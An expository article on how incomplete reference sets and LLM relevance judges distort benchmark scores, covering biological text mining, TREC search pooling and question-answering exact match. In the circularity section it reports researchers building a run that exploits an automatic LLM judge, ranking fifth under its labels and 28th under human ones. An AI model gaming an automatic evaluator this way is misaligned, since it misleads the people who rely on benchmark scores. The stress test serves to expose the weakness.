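# Correct answers missing from the reference set: how benchmarks mark them wrong and what reduces the error

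## How an incomplete reference makes a correct answer count as wrong

A benchmark is a standard test on which researchers compare computer systems. Many benchmarks grade answers against a reference set, a list of the answers, facts, documents or defects that the benchmark treats as correct. Experts usually compile the list by hand, and they rarely find everything. When a system gives a correct answer that the experts missed, the grader marks it wrong because it isn't on the list. The problem occurs in tests of search engines, question answering, biological text mining and bug finding, and it is older than the large language models (LLMs) now evaluated on many of these tests.

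Rodríguez-Penagos, Salgado and colleagues (2007), in *Automatic reconstruction of a bacterial regulatory network using Natural Language Processing*, describe a program that read papers about the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and extracted statements that a protein switches a gene on or off. They graded the output against RegulonDB, a hand-curated database of such interactions. A biologist then reviewed 481 extracted interactions that were missing from RegulonDB and found 91 that could be added to it. The automatic grader had counted all 91 as errors. Such gaps had several causes, including that curators had never retrieved the paper reporting the interaction or that the paper used an unusual name for the gene.

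Researchers now grade LLMs by the same rule. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026) gave three models the gene lists of published signaling networks, which map the molecules that activate or inhibit one another inside a cell, and asked for the connections. The reference network for enlargement of heart muscle cells has 191 connections among 106 nodes. Since 106 nodes allow 11,236 directed connections, the benchmark counts any of the other 11,045 as a false positive if a model names it. Tewari and colleagues advise caution about that label because some of these connections may be real. As an indirect check, they kept the models' unlisted connections in the simulated networks and compared the predictions with laboratory experiments. Predictions improved substantially for the network of fibroblasts, the cells that build connective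 tissue, but barely improved and sometimes got worse for the other two networks. The fibroblast result suggests that some unlisted connections are real, although keeping them also made the networks denser, which may explain part of the gain.

### Terms

A grader *matches* an answer when it pairs the answer with a reference item. A true positive is an answer with a match, a false positive is an answer without one, and a false negative is a reference item that no answer matched. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are true positives. Recall is the share of reference items that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low when either is low.

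*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) defines precision as the fraction of extracted data points that are correct, which is what a user wants to know, but adds that most studies compute it against small hand-annotated sets. Those studies count only the answers that match the set, so a correct answer counts as wrong if the set lacks it. Measured precision is the share of a system's answers that match the reference set, and true precision is the share that are correct. An unmatched answer is one the grader could not pair with a reference item, whether true or false. An unlisted correct answer is true but absent from the reference set.

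The grader may be an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another system's output. In *From archive to resource* (2026), a paper on extracting data from old study reports, the judge receives the extracted value, the curator's value and a description of the field, and returns "Correct", "Partially Correct" or "Incorrect". "Oral" gets partial credit where the curator wrote "Oral Gavage". The judge makes matching more flexible but cannot add missing answers to the reference, so a value for which the curator recorded nothing still counts as a false positive.

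Counting every unmatched answer as false follows the closed-world assumption that anything missing from the reference set is false. Under the open-world assumption, whether a missing answer is true is unknown. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) explain the difference in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* for knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. If a full graph holds every true fact about some set of entities and a test graph holds only the recorded ones, a link missing from the full graph is false, but one missing from the test graph may be false or just unrecorded. Škunca and Dessimoz (2015) point out in *Phylogenetic Profiling* that counting predictions as false positives because a gene function database does not list them biases the result.

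The closed-world rule is sound where the list is complete, and *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) uses weather as one such domain. Whether the rule is sound can also depend on the question. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could reconstruct the 1911 edition of Roget's Thesaurus. Under "Greatness" the model gave "Power", "Influence", "Eminence" and "Excellence", none of which the edition lists there. These answers fail as a reconstruction of the book, but they are not obviously wrong as a statement about which English words are related.

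In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) build the closed-world rule into the questions. Their benchmark draws on databases covering more than 190,000 human genes. Where the databases record no value for an attribute, the expected reply is "no right answer", and choosing any substantive option counts as hallucination. This usefully rewards a model for admitting ignorance. But some of these questions ask which chromosome a gene is on, and a gene has a location whether or not a curator has entered it, so the answer key describes only what the databases record.

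Some claims are context-specific, meaning they hold only under certain conditions, such as in a particular cell type, disease, treatment or population. For example, a protein may mark a cell type in one tissue but not in another. Whether an unlisted answer is correct can therefore depend on conditions that are not given in either the answer or the reference list.

### Three faults that look alike in a score

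A reference set can lower a system's score by omitting a correct answer, listing it in different words, or being wrong itself. The score alone does not show which of these faults lowered it.

Wording matters most when answers are free-form. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports that looser matching criteria raised F1 substantially on open-ended extraction but changed it little on tasks with a single final answer. Differences in naming can also prevent a match. In *GeneReL*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to extract 13,710 gene interactions from papers on the plant *Arabidopsis*, but could translate both gene names into standard identifiers for only 6,569 of them. They excluded the rest from their comparison with other databases, which would otherwise have counted them all as unmatched.

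*Beyond Questions* (2026) checked the reference for a test of what LLMs know about 500 entities by grading the reference facts as though a model had produced them. Facts from Wikipedia reached 91.5% precision, but the whole reference, which also drew on other web pages, reached only 64.1%. The shortfall came mostly from noisy or off-topic web facts and from the judge's failure to retrieve the supporting passage, so the 64.1% figure reflects errors in both the reference and the grading.

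Looser matching doesn't help when a correct answer is missing from the reference set, because there is nothing for it to match. Someone has to adjudicate, which means checking the unmatched answers against evidence before scoring them, or at least checking a sample and using the results to correct the score.

Some answers missing from the reference turn out to be wrong when checked. Of Park and colleagues' 6,569 comparable interactions, 86.0% were absent from IntAct, a curated database of molecular interactions. Park and colleagues checked 100 high-confidence interactions from the absent group against their source sentences, and 69% passed, compared with 90% in a sample from the whole database. Most of the difference came from misidentified genes. The check tested only whether the extraction was faithful to the paper, which is a weaker standard than biological truth. Even so, it shows that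 unmatched answers can be mostly sound but still worse than average, so counting them all as correct would also be a mistake.

### Measured precision is true precision times coverage

Suppose a system gives *n* answers, *c* of them correct, and the reference lists *m* of those *c*. Assume for the moment that the grader never misses a match and that the list contains no false entries, which leaves omission as the only fault. Coverage is the share of the system's correct answers that the reference lists, or *m*/*c*. Then:

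measured precision = *m*/*n* = (*c*/*n*) × (*m*/*c*) = true precision × coverage

Coverage depends on both the system and the reference, so two systems graded on the same list can have very different coverage if they find different answers.

An incomplete reference also changes measured recall, and can raise it. If *T* true answers exist and the reference lists *R* of them, measured recall is *m*/*R* and true recall is *c*/*T*. Measured recall therefore equals true recall × coverage ÷ (*R*/*T*). It is higher than true recall when the reference lists a larger share of the system's correct answers than of all true answers.

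Take a case with 200 true answers, of which the reference lists 80. Two systems give 100 answers each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 90 |
| Correct and listed | 60 | 45 |
| Coverage | 75% | 50% |
| Measured precision | 60% | 45% |
| True precision | 80% | 90% |
| Measured recall (of 80 listed) | 75% | 56% |
| True recall (of 200 true) | 40% | 45% |
| Measured F1 | 67% | 50% |
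| True F1 | 53% | 60% |

System A scores higher than System B on every metric when graded against the incomplete reference, even though B is actually better on all of them. B found 45 correct answers that were missing from the reference, compared with 20 for A, and the grader marked them all as wrong.

In the RegulonDB study, 41% of the 2,649 interactions the program extracted matched the database. A manual review of 96 extractions found 84% basically correct. Dividing 41% by 84% puts coverage at about one half. But "basically correct" meant a correct reading of the sentence, and RegulonDB covers only one kind of regulation in one organism. Rodríguez-Penagos and colleagues estimated that about 290 of the 1,545 unmatched interactions could be added to the database after review. If only those 290 and the original matches count as correct, true precision is about 53% and coverage about 79%.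 An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as correct before using the formula.

### When omissions change the ranking

If every system has the same coverage, omissions scale all the measured precisions by the same factor and don't change the ranking. With 50% coverage for both, systems A and B would score 40% and 45% instead of 80% and 90%, and B would still rightly rank first. But the gap between them would shrink from ten points to five, and a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

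The order reverses when one system's advantage in coverage is larger than the other's advantage in true precision. In the example, B's true precision is 1.125 times A's, but A's coverage is 1.5 times B's, so A ranks first. A would rank first with any coverage ratio above 1.125.

Missing answers can distort the scores of ranked lists even when coverage is equal. A common measure, the mean reciprocal rank, gives a listed answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then averages these points. Yang and colleagues asked a knowledge-graph model which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The key listed swimming and sailing. The model ranked both fifth, for a score of 0.20. It ranked water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping ahead of them, all of which were part of those Games. After the researchers added the missing sports they had found among the model's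 first 30 predictions, the score rose to 0.82.

They also derived that when the key omits answers at random, regardless of which ones the model finds, the expected score on this measure grows only with the logarithm of the share of true answers the model recognises. With 20 true answers, half of them missing from the key, their approximation gives a score of about 0.22 for a model that recognises half of the true answers and about 0.28 for one that recognises them all. Variation between questions can be larger than that difference, so the stronger of two models can get the lower score.

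Equal coverage is a strong assumption. In *Interaction-finder*, Chapman and Lassmann (2026) compared a tool that searches the literature for biological associations with a single prompt to an LLM, which relies on what the model remembers from training. For links between diseases and genes, 72% of the prompt's answers matched the reference, against 31% of the tool's. The prompt recovered 6% of the listed links and the tool 26%. Chapman and Lassmann do not call these figures precision and recall, because the reference is incomplete. When a separate LLM judge rated the plausibility of the tool's unlisted disease–gene pairs, 79% of them fitted the pattern of listed pairs better than that of deliberately implausible ones. They treat this as an upper bound, since the implausible pairs were probably easier to reject than realistic mistakes would be. The result still makes the 72-to-31 comparison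 a poor guide to which of the two has the higher true precision. The check does not settle that question, because it covers only the tool's output.

Newer correct findings are especially likely to be marked wrong. Among the tool's pairs whose supporting papers all dated from 2020 or later, 92–93% were absent from the reference, compared with 67–83% of its pairs overall, averaged over topics in each of three fields. Newer claims may also be wrong more often, so omissions may not explain the whole difference. Sorting results by number of supporting papers placed 63% of the reference pairs that could fit in the top 20 there, but only 41% when the test counted just the pairs first supported after 2020. Chapman and Lassmann chose a sort that discounts older papers, which gave 61% and 57%. A developer who looked only at the score on the full reference would have kept the first sort, which ranks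 recent discoveries lower.

### Why reference sets are sparse

Curators must find each paper, read it and enter the result in a fixed format, and the literature grows faster than they can read it. Park and colleagues cite an estimate that curators reach only about 30% of the relevant papers on *Arabidopsis*. At RegulonDB, curators set aside between 50% and 75% of the papers that their keyword searches returned. Many of those were presumably irrelevant, but the 91 overlooked interactions came from abstracts that the same searches had found. Wu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), who work on Reactome, a large database of biological pathways, argue in *Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways* that manual curation would not keep pace even with unlimited funding.

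Reference lists also go out of date. Wu and colleagues counted 545 human genes that had no entry in release 71 of their database but had one by release 90. A benchmark that still used release 71 would have no entry to match a correct answer about any of these genes. The three signaling networks in the 2026 test of LLMs date from 2012, 2016 and 2017. In reply to a reviewer, Tewari and colleagues say that some of the models' supposed false positives may be interactions that laboratories have demonstrated since then.

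Researchers also study some genes more than others, and reference sets reflect this imbalance. In Park and colleagues' database, the 50 best-connected genes account for 24% of all connections, partly because they are biologically important and partly because researchers have studied them more often. Huang and colleagues found that human genes with provisional names, those beginning with "LOC", have very few associated papers, and that LLMs answer questions about them much less accurately. A model that finds true facts about obscure genes will therefore tend to have lower coverage on the same list than one that repeats well-known facts about well-known genes.

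## Search engine tests and documents nobody judged

The list of relevant documents in a search engine test is always incomplete, because nobody can read millions of documents for every query. But the people who build these tests also record the documents they rejected, whereas a database such as RegulonDB lists only the interactions its curators accepted. An evaluator can therefore tell a document that someone judged irrelevant from one that nobody judged.

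### Building a test collection

A test collection is a fixed set of documents and queries, with human judgments of which documents are relevant to which query. Many of the best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised every year since 1992. The organisers publish the documents and a set of queries, or topics. Research teams run their systems on the topics and send back a ranked list of documents for each one. The lists from one system make up a run. The organisers then merge the top *k* documents from every run into a pool and drop the duplicates, a procedure known as depth-*k* pooling. Assessors read and grade every document in the pool. (Some tests of literature search skip the judging and treat a published review's citation list as the relevant set.)

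Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, describe a recent example from the TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation, where language models write answers from retrieved text. The track received 77 runs over a collection of 113.5 million web passages. For the topics that humans judged in full, the top 20 passages from each run were pooled. On average, the assessors graded 157 of the 332 pooled passages per topic as at least related to the query, and they did not see the other 99.999% of the collection.

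A *hole* is a document that a system returns but nobody has judged. Evaluators usually count holes as non-relevant, which is the closed-world assumption again. This does little harm to the runs that formed the pool, because assessors have judged all of their top *k* results. But a later system may return relevant documents that no earlier system ranked highly, and it gets no credit for them. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, give the example of a pool built only from systems that use BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain. Later systems that use BM25 would probably score higher on that collection than equally good systems that don't.

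### How large the penalty is

Justin Zobel introduced the usual check for this bias in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). He took a run that had contributed to the pool, removed the relevant documents that only it had found from the judgments, and scored it again as if it had arrived after judging. On the TREC-5 collection, counting those documents raised a run's average precision by 0.5% on average and by 3.5% at most. Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems were reliable, although the pools had probably missed many relevant documents.

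The penalty was small because when one run found a relevant document, another run had usually found it too. This overlap suggests that the penalty would also be small for a new system that resembles the ones in the pool, but it is weaker evidence about a system that works differently.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the penalty may be much larger. Meng and colleagues retrieved 1,000 passages per query with BM25, then reordered them with each of eight re-rankers, which are models that need more computation than the first search. One was Rank1, a newer model that writes out its reasoning before deciding whether a passage is relevant. On the 2021 TREC Deep Learning collection, assessors had judged 97% of the top ten results from a conventional re-ranker, RankLLaMA-7B, but only 76% of those from Rank1-7B. Rank1-7B's top ten therefore contained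 more than two unjudged passages on average, each counted as irrelevant. Its mean average precision was 0.272, against 0.339 for RankLLaMA-7B. The 2019 and 2020 collections showed the same pattern.

Meng and colleagues think the holes probably made Rank1's performance look worse than it is. They also used the same models to label passages as relevant or not, and Rank1-7B agreed with the human assessors on the 2021 collection more often than RankLLaMA-7B did. It would therefore be odd if Rank1-7B were worse at ranking. But nobody has judged the missing passages, so the true order of the two systems is unknown.

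### Metrics for missing judgments

One response is to change the metric so that holes do less damage. The starting point is average precision. For each relevant document, the evaluator computes precision at its rank, meaning the share of documents down to that point that are relevant, and then averages:

average precision = (1/*R*) × Σ *P*(*k*)

Here *R* is the number of documents judged relevant, and the sum runs over the ranks *k* at which they appear. A relevant document that the system never returns adds zero.

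Suppose a system returns five documents for a query, in this order: relevant, unjudged, relevant, non-relevant, relevant. Suppose also that no other documents have been judged, so *R*, the number of known relevant documents, is 3. If the unjudged document counts as non-relevant, the score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.76. If it is actually relevant, *R* is 4 and the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5)/4 = 0.95.

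The simplest alternative is to delete the unjudged documents, move the rest up, and score the resulting *condensed list*. The list becomes relevant, relevant, non-relevant, relevant, and its average precision is 0.92. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, filtered out unjudged results to compare human and LLM labels on the same passages. Condensing removes the penalty for unjudged documents even when they are irrelevant. If a system puts eight irrelevant, unjudged pages between two relevant ones, its average precision should be 0.60, but the condensed list scores a perfect 1.

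Buckley and Voorhees proposed *bpref*, short for binary preference, in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (2004). It checks how often the system ranks judged relevant documents above judged non-relevant ones, and ignores everything else:

bpref = (1/*R*) × Σ (1 − *n*/min(*R*, *N*))

*N* is the number of documents judged non-relevant. For each relevant document that the system returns, *n* is the number of judged non-relevant documents above it, capped at min(*R*, *N*). In the example, the first two relevant documents have none above them and score 1 each. The third has one above it, and since *N* is 1, it scores 1 − 1/1 = 0. The result is 2/3, or 0.67. That is lower than either possible value of average precision, because with only one judged non-relevant document, any relevant document ranked below it gets no credit. The original formula divided *n* by *R* alone, which would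 give 0.89 here. So a bpref score is useful for comparing systems on the same judgments, but it doesn't estimate average precision.

*Inferred average precision* does. Yilmaz and Aslam introduced it in *Estimating Average Precision with Incomplete and Imperfect Judgments* (2006) for collections whose assessors judge a random sample of the pool. For a relevant document at rank *k*, the expected precision is:

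1/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × (*p*/(*k* − 1)) × (*r*/(*r* + *s*))

The first term counts the relevant document itself. In the second, *p* is the number of documents above it that were in the pool, and *r* and *s* are the numbers above it that assessors judged relevant and non-relevant. The evaluator thus assumes that the unsampled pool documents above rank *k* are relevant as often as the sampled ones. In practice, a small constant prevents division by zero, and at rank 1 the expected precision is 1. The evaluator averages the result over the judged relevant documents.

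If the unjudged document in the example was in the pool but not in the sample, the three terms are 1, 1 and 0.73, and inferred average precision is 0.91. If it was outside the pool, the terms are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and the score is 0.76, the same as under the closed-world rule.

| Method | Treatment of the unjudged document | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | Non-relevant | 0.76 |
| Average precision | Relevant | 0.95 |
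| Average precision on a condensed list | Deleted | 0.92 |
| Inferred average precision | In the pool but not in the sample | 0.91 |
| Inferred average precision | Outside the pool | 0.76 |
| bpref | Ignored | 0.67 |

Inferred average precision therefore reduces the work of judging a pool, but it doesn't help a new system that retrieves documents from outside that pool. Condensed lists and bpref remove that system's penalty, but only by ignoring its unjudged results, whether good or bad. None of these formulas can show whether the new documents are relevant, so a person or a machine has to read them.

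### Filling the holes with LLM labels

Predicting missing judgments is an older idea than LLMs. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) credits Büttcher and colleagues with first proposing it. LLMs made it easy, because a model can grade a passage from written instructions and a few examples. Two studies from 2024 tested the idea and reached opposite conclusions.

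Both relied on rank correlation. Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same systems. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2, which is 5% when τ is 0.9.

Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin started from complete TREC judgments for 2019, 2020 and 2021, which grade documents from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). They randomly deleted between 10% and 90% of the labels at grades 1, 2 and 3, then asked an LLM to supply the missing ones, giving it two judged examples of each grade. They used the repaired labels to rank the systems submitted to TREC and compared the result with the ranking from the full human labels. When they deleted 90%, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.92 to 0.93 with labels from GPT-3.5 and 0.86 to 0.89 with labels from Vicuña-7B,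 a small open model. Treating the deleted labels as irrelevant gave a τ of only 0.51 to 0.72.

A good ranking did not guarantee accurate scores. One check used data from 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, to score a BM25 system with 90% of the judgments missing. The measure was nDCG@10, which gives more credit when results with higher grades appear nearer the top of the first ten. Human labels gave a score of 0.263, GPT-3.5's labels gave 0.272, and Vicuña's gave 0.155.

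Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, used a design closer to Zobel's. They took a collection from a TREC track on conversational search, with 28 runs and a pool of each run's top ten passages. For one run at a time, they deleted the judgments for passages that only this run had returned, replaced them with ChatGPT's labels, and recorded how many places the run moved in the ranking. Runs with more missing judgments moved further. For a new system with many missing judgments, they advise having the LLM relabel the whole pool instead of mixing its labels with human ones.

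The designs differ in three ways that explain most of the disagreement. The first study spread the holes at random over all systems, so the LLM's errors affected every system to a similar degree. The second put all the holes in one run, so that run's passages had ChatGPT's labels while its competitors' had human ones. ChatGPT was also far more generous. On a test set of 917 query–passage pairs, it gave the top grade to 222, while the human assessors gave it to 23. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues suspect that their prompt contributed, because its only example was an ideal answer with the top grade.

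Suppose an old and a new search system each return ten documents, five of them relevant. Assessors have judged all ten from the old system, so it scores 50% precision. They haven't judged four of the new system's documents, two of which are relevant. If unjudged documents count as non-relevant, the new system scores 30%. If an LLM judges those four and accepts every relevant document and half of the irrelevant ones, the new system scores 60%. With eight unjudged documents, half of them relevant, the new system's two scores become 10% and 70%. If the same LLM judges all the documents from both systems, each scores 75%, which is too high but correctly shows a tie.

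Another difference is which labels the researchers deleted. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin deleted labels only for documents that humans had graded as related or better, so the LLM never had to reject a wholly irrelevant one. Real holes contain many wholly irrelevant documents, and a generous judge does the most damage on these. In the conversational collection, ChatGPT's agreement with humans depended heavily on the mix of relevant and non-relevant passages. Its best prompt reached a Cohen's κ (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.54 on the test set, which had roughly equal numbers of each, but only 0.27 on the full pool, where most passages were non-relevant.

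The studies also measured different outcomes. A ranking of 28 runs contains 378 pairs. If one run moves seven places and the others keep their order, only seven pairs swap, and τ is still 0.96. That might satisfy a benchmark's maintainers, but it would not satisfy a researcher whose new system was the run that moved.

In the second study, when Abbasiantaeb and colleagues filled the holes with labels from Llama 3, the runs stayed close to their original places however many holes they had. This result has no good explanation yet. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute it to Llama's closer agreement with the human labels, but only the versions they had fine-tuned on human judgments agreed more closely. The version that filled the holes had no such training, and its κ on the test set was 0.13, far below ChatGPT's.

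### Relabelling the whole pool

If the same judge labels every system's results, a generous judge raises all the scores but may not change the systems' ranking. TREC's organisers tested this on a large scale in 2024. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues had human assessors judge 27 topics in the usual way and ran an LLM judge, UMBRELA, over the same pools. UMBRELA is an open-source tool that sends GPT-4o a grading prompt modelled on one from Microsoft's Bing. The organisers had collected the topics from recent search logs only weeks before, so GPT-4o could not have learned the human judgments in training.

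When scores were averaged over topics, the human and LLM labels ranked the 77 runs similarly, with a τ of 0.89 on nDCG@20. On single topics τ averaged only 0.55, so the overall agreement depends on errors cancelling out across topics. UMBRELA, the LLM judge, graded more leniently, placing 110 passages per topic in the top two grades, against 84 for the humans. One passage described the Roman general Marius through clues without naming him. UMBRELA inferred the connection and gave the passage full marks, while the human assessor marked it non-relevant.

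Agreement was higher on measures that look at the top 100 results, with a τ of 0.94 on nDCG@100. The paper's explanation is that longer lists give more stable scores. Another likely cause is that the pool held only the top 20 results of each run. Many passages between ranks 21 and 100 therefore had no label from either judge and counted as non-relevant in both rankings, so the judges could not disagree about them.

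Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace human assessors when the aim is to rank runs. They also tried two mixed procedures, in which assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, with or without its grades. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) had suggested a similar division of labour in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*. Filtering the passages cut the assessors' reading by about 40%, but the resulting rankings were no closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's own. The comparison put the mixed procedures at a disadvantage, because each covered different topics from the fully manual assessment, while UMBRELA's labels covered the same ones.

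The organisers repeated the exercise in 2025 with longer, multi-part queries and several models as judges, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) again reports close agreement on the overall ranking of runs and more scatter on single queries. Humans judged 22 queries. In the published nDCG@30 scores, human and automatic labels put the same two runs first and the same ten runs in the top ten. Within that ten, the two sets of labels order 11 of the 45 pairs differently (τ = 0.51). Several of these runs had nearly identical scores, so some swaps would be likely with any second set of labels.

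Whether LLM labels are good enough also depends on the metric. *NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, finds them adequate for comparing systems on nDCG@10 and mean reciprocal rank, but not on precision or recall in the top ten. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that several open models overrated relevance, but did so less when they only had to choose between relevant and non-relevant. Passage length and words copied from the query also influenced the labels. A model influenced by copied query words would overrate systems that match keywords.

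### The circularity dispute

The main objection to LLM judges is that judging relevance and ranking by relevance are the same task. Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that an LLM judge is just another ranking system. If developers build the same model into their search engines, the test measures agreement with the model rather than usefulness to people.

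They support this with three pieces of evidence from the 2024 track. First, weak systems are easy to tell apart, which raises the overall correlation. Among the top 20 runs, τ between the human and UMBRELA rankings was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite order. Researchers who claim to have beaten the state of the art are comparing systems in this range.

The second is a run that Clarke's team designed to exploit an automatic judge. They gathered the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them and then compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted the resulting ranking. The run came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels.

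Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to rank its results. They reordered every submitted run by UMBRELA's labels, then scored the runs with both UMBRELA's labels and human ones. The rank correlation (τ) between the two sets of scores fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and was −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Yet the reordering also improved the runs according to the human labels, so developers would want to use UMBRELA for ranking, and it would then stop working as an independent test.

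Balog and colleagues looked for the bias in systems not designed to exploit the judge. They used human labels to put each query's BM25 results in perfect order, then compared that ordering with seven LLM-based rankers. By human labels on the 2019 data, the perfect ordering scored 0.89 and the best LLM ranker scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the perfect ordering scored 0.86 and all seven LLM rankers scored higher, from 0.88 to 0.95.

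This result probably overstates the bias, because the same human labels were used to produce the perfect ordering and to score it, so any mistakes in them count in its favour. A comparison among the LLM rankers avoids that problem. On the 2020 data, two rankers based on Google's older FLAN models scored up to 0.02 higher than one based on Gemini under the human labels, but all three usable Gemini judges put the Gemini ranker first. Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge preferred text written by an LLM, since the grades did not rise when they had Gemini rewrite the passages.

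Meng and colleagues found a stronger preference when the judge and ranker were the same model. Each re-ranker they used as a judge tended to give its own rankings the highest scores, followed by those of related models. The 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA scored its own rankings highest and the 13-billion version's second, and the 13-billion version did the reverse. Judges built on RankLLaMA and the older monoT5 scored Rank1 far lower, in some cases barely above plain BM25. Using those judges to label Rank1's unjudged documents would have replaced the bias against it from missing labels with the judges' own bias against it.

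Close systems are hard to order with any labels, and 27 topics are few, so a τ of 0.51 among the top 20 runs may not be much worse than a second human assessor would achieve. This is unknown because the 2024 study did not have the budget for two people to judge the same topics. The simulation also describes a future in which every team uses the judge's exact labels, which was not the situation in 2024. But this defence of LLM judges weakens as search engines come to rely on LLMs. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) caution that their tests of an LLM judge used systems from before 2024 and may not carry over to newer ones with LLM components.

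A more practical reply is to keep human assessors and use the LLM to choose which documents they judge. In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2025) have the LLM assign a probability to each possible grade for a document. Assessors judge the document whose two likeliest grades are closest in probability, because the LLM is least certain about it. Their judgments train a small statistical model that corrects the LLM's probabilities, and the corrected probabilities determine which document they judge next. When the budget runs out, the corrected LLM labels the remaining documents.

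On the TREC-8 collection, with 131 systems and about 87,000 judgments, human assessors were limited to one judgment in 64, or roughly 1,360. The combined method produced a ranking with a τ of 0.88 against the ranking from the full judgments. Labels from the LLM alone gave 0.79, as did using the human judgments on random documents and the LLM for the rest. Using the human judgments on a shallower pool, with no LLM, gave 0.70. With LLM labels alone, one system fell 99 places below its correct rank. With the combined method, the largest fall was 50 places, which is still a large error.

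The gain depends on how poor the LLM's labels are. On a collection of COVID-19 research papers, the LLM alone reached 0.95, and adding the same share of human judgments improved this very little. On TREC-8, ordinary pooling did as well as the combined method when the budget was half the full judgments. The "full judgments" in all these comparisons came from depth-*k* pools, so the experiment did not test how well the method handles relevant documents that no submitted run ranked highly.

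## Question answering and answers missing from the key

In a question answering benchmark, the reference set is the answer key, which often holds only one or two short answers per question. The benchmark's builders usually write the key before the systems they will test exist, whereas the organisers of a search engine test collect results from many systems before anyone judges them.

### Exact match

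NQ-open, a typical example, has a test set of 3,610 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, each with a short list of accepted answers. The standard metric is exact match, which ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles but otherwise counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to an entry in the key. For the question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", the key has "Peking", so "Jicheng", an older name for the city, and "It was known as Peking" both score zero.

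The best-known measurement of this error comes from Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They drew 301 questions at random from NQ-open and collected answers from 12 systems, which gave 1,490 distinct question–answer pairs. Ten systems looked up answers in Wikipedia. The other two were InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answering from memory with either 64 example questions and answers in its prompt or none. Two of the researchers judged every pair using a search engine, without knowing which system had given the answer or whether it was in the key. A third judge settled the 202 pairs on which they disagreed. The team then added the accepted answers to the key and rescored the systems.

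| System | Exact match | Manual judging |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

Accuracy was 24 points higher on average under manual judging than under exact match across the 12 systems, and about 18 points higher across the ten that used Wikipedia. EMDR² had the highest exact-match score and InstructGPT with examples had the second lowest, but InstructGPT ranked first under manual judging. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was only 0.23.

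InstructGPT gained most because it tended to answer in whole sentences, which can never be identical to a two-word key. Wang, Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) by accepting an LLM's answer if it contained any entry in the key. They also judged the answers of five systems by hand, on 3,020 questions from the same source as NQ-open and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Manual accuracy was still 10 to 17 points higher than automatic accuracy on the first set and 7 to 8 points higher on the second. On the first set, GPT-4 scored 61.8% under automatic marking and 78.8% under manual marking.

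### What the rejected answers were

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected by how they differed from the key. About half (50.3%) meant the same as an entry in the key but used different words, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Another 15.0% were more or less specific than the key, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960".

The category closest to correct answers missing from the key is questions with several correct answers, which accounts for 20.6% of the rejected answers. The key to a question about strict nature reserves in the Philippines lists six, but there are more. Another question asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and its key omits the Postal Service. But this category also includes some differences in wording, such as "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" where the key has "between 1881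 and 1885". A further 14% of the rejected answers came from ambiguous questions or wrong keys. One key gave the K'iche as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, so "Mestizos" counted as wrong.

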